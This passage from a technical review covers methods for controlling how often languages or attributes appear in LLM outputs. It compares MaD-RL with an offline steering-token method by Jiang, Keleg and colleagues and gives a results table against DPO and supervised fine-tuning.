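The other experiments also rewarded correctness. The model solved mathematics problems in one of five languages, or programming problems in one of five programming languages, and the prompt did not specify which. The original model wrote almost everything in English or Python, so Kulkarni and colleagues first fine-tuned it until all five languages appeared in each task. Reinforcement learning on correctness alone then shifted it towards Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on the harder MATH problems and Python in programming.

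MaD-RL kept the language shares close to equal on new mathematics problems. The median divergence on GSM8K was below 0.005. A model would score about that if it used one language for 26 per cent of solutions, another for 14 per cent and each of the other three for 20 per cent. When the target excluded two languages, reverse KL had the best median fit on all three datasets, between 0.0059 and 0.0065, while the squared difference reached 0.0949 in programming. These figures pool all 800 solutions from a run, so a model could match the target overall without matching it on individual problems, for example by solving one only in Hindi and the next only in French.

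Training for control over the distribution lowered median accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone. The method can also lose a category altogether, and in some runs a requested category fell below 2 per cent. If every response in a group belongs to the same category, they all receive the same distributional reward. That reward cancels out when the algorithm compares the responses, so it can't bring the missing categories back.

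MaD-RL trains online, counting categories in fresh samples from the current policy and correcting the policy whenever their shares differ from the target. Its success is therefore not evidence that an offline method, which never observes those samples, could also reach the target distribution.

### An offline test of frequencies

*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) measures how often attributes appear in a model's outputs after training on stored responses. The prompts asked for text about people in 39 British and American occupations. The targets were equal shares of each gender, race or sentiment, or gender shares that matched employment statistics. The preferred responses had the target proportions, and each rejected response had a different attribute from the preferred one. The table shows the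 average error in the share of each attribute over six tasks, with 100 outputs per occupation.

| Model | Before training | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning | Steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.267 | 0.333 | 0.135 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.238 | 0.317 | 0.102 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.222 | 0.324 | 0.131 | 0.116 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.280 | 0.307 | 0.142 | 0.103 |

The last column shows Jiang and colleagues' own method, which adds one new token for each attribute. The model writes this token before its response. A forward KL loss fits the probabilities of these tokens to the target shares, and the KTO loss trains the model to write text that matches the token. This turns the frequency of an attribute into the probability of a single token, so errors cannot build up over a long response.

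When the target was equal shares of men and women, the method's errors ranged from 0.046 to 0.101, and supervised fine-tuning's ranged from 0.049 to 0.086. A perfectly balanced model would have an error of about 0.040 with 100 samples, so the best results are close to the limit of the measurement. Offline training can evidently control a broad attribute when the loss specifies its frequency.

When the target was equal gender shares, DPO had an error of 0.500 with all four models and in both countries. This is the highest possible error, so the outputs for every occupation were all male or all female. DPO's theory instead predicts that the policy will keep the reference model's proportions, because the best margin is zero when half of the labels favour each gender.

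For unequal shares, DPO would usually miss the target even with perfect training. If 80 per cent of the labels favour male responses, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of a male response by 4^(1/β), which is about a million at β = 0.1. If the reference model is evenly balanced, the optimum produces the intended 80 per cent only at β = 1. This mismatch between the share of labels and the optimal share of outputs explains part of DPO's poor result. Jiang and colleagues specified the frequencies directly and used no reward scores, so their experiment does not test the targets that QRPO or RAO derive from rewards.
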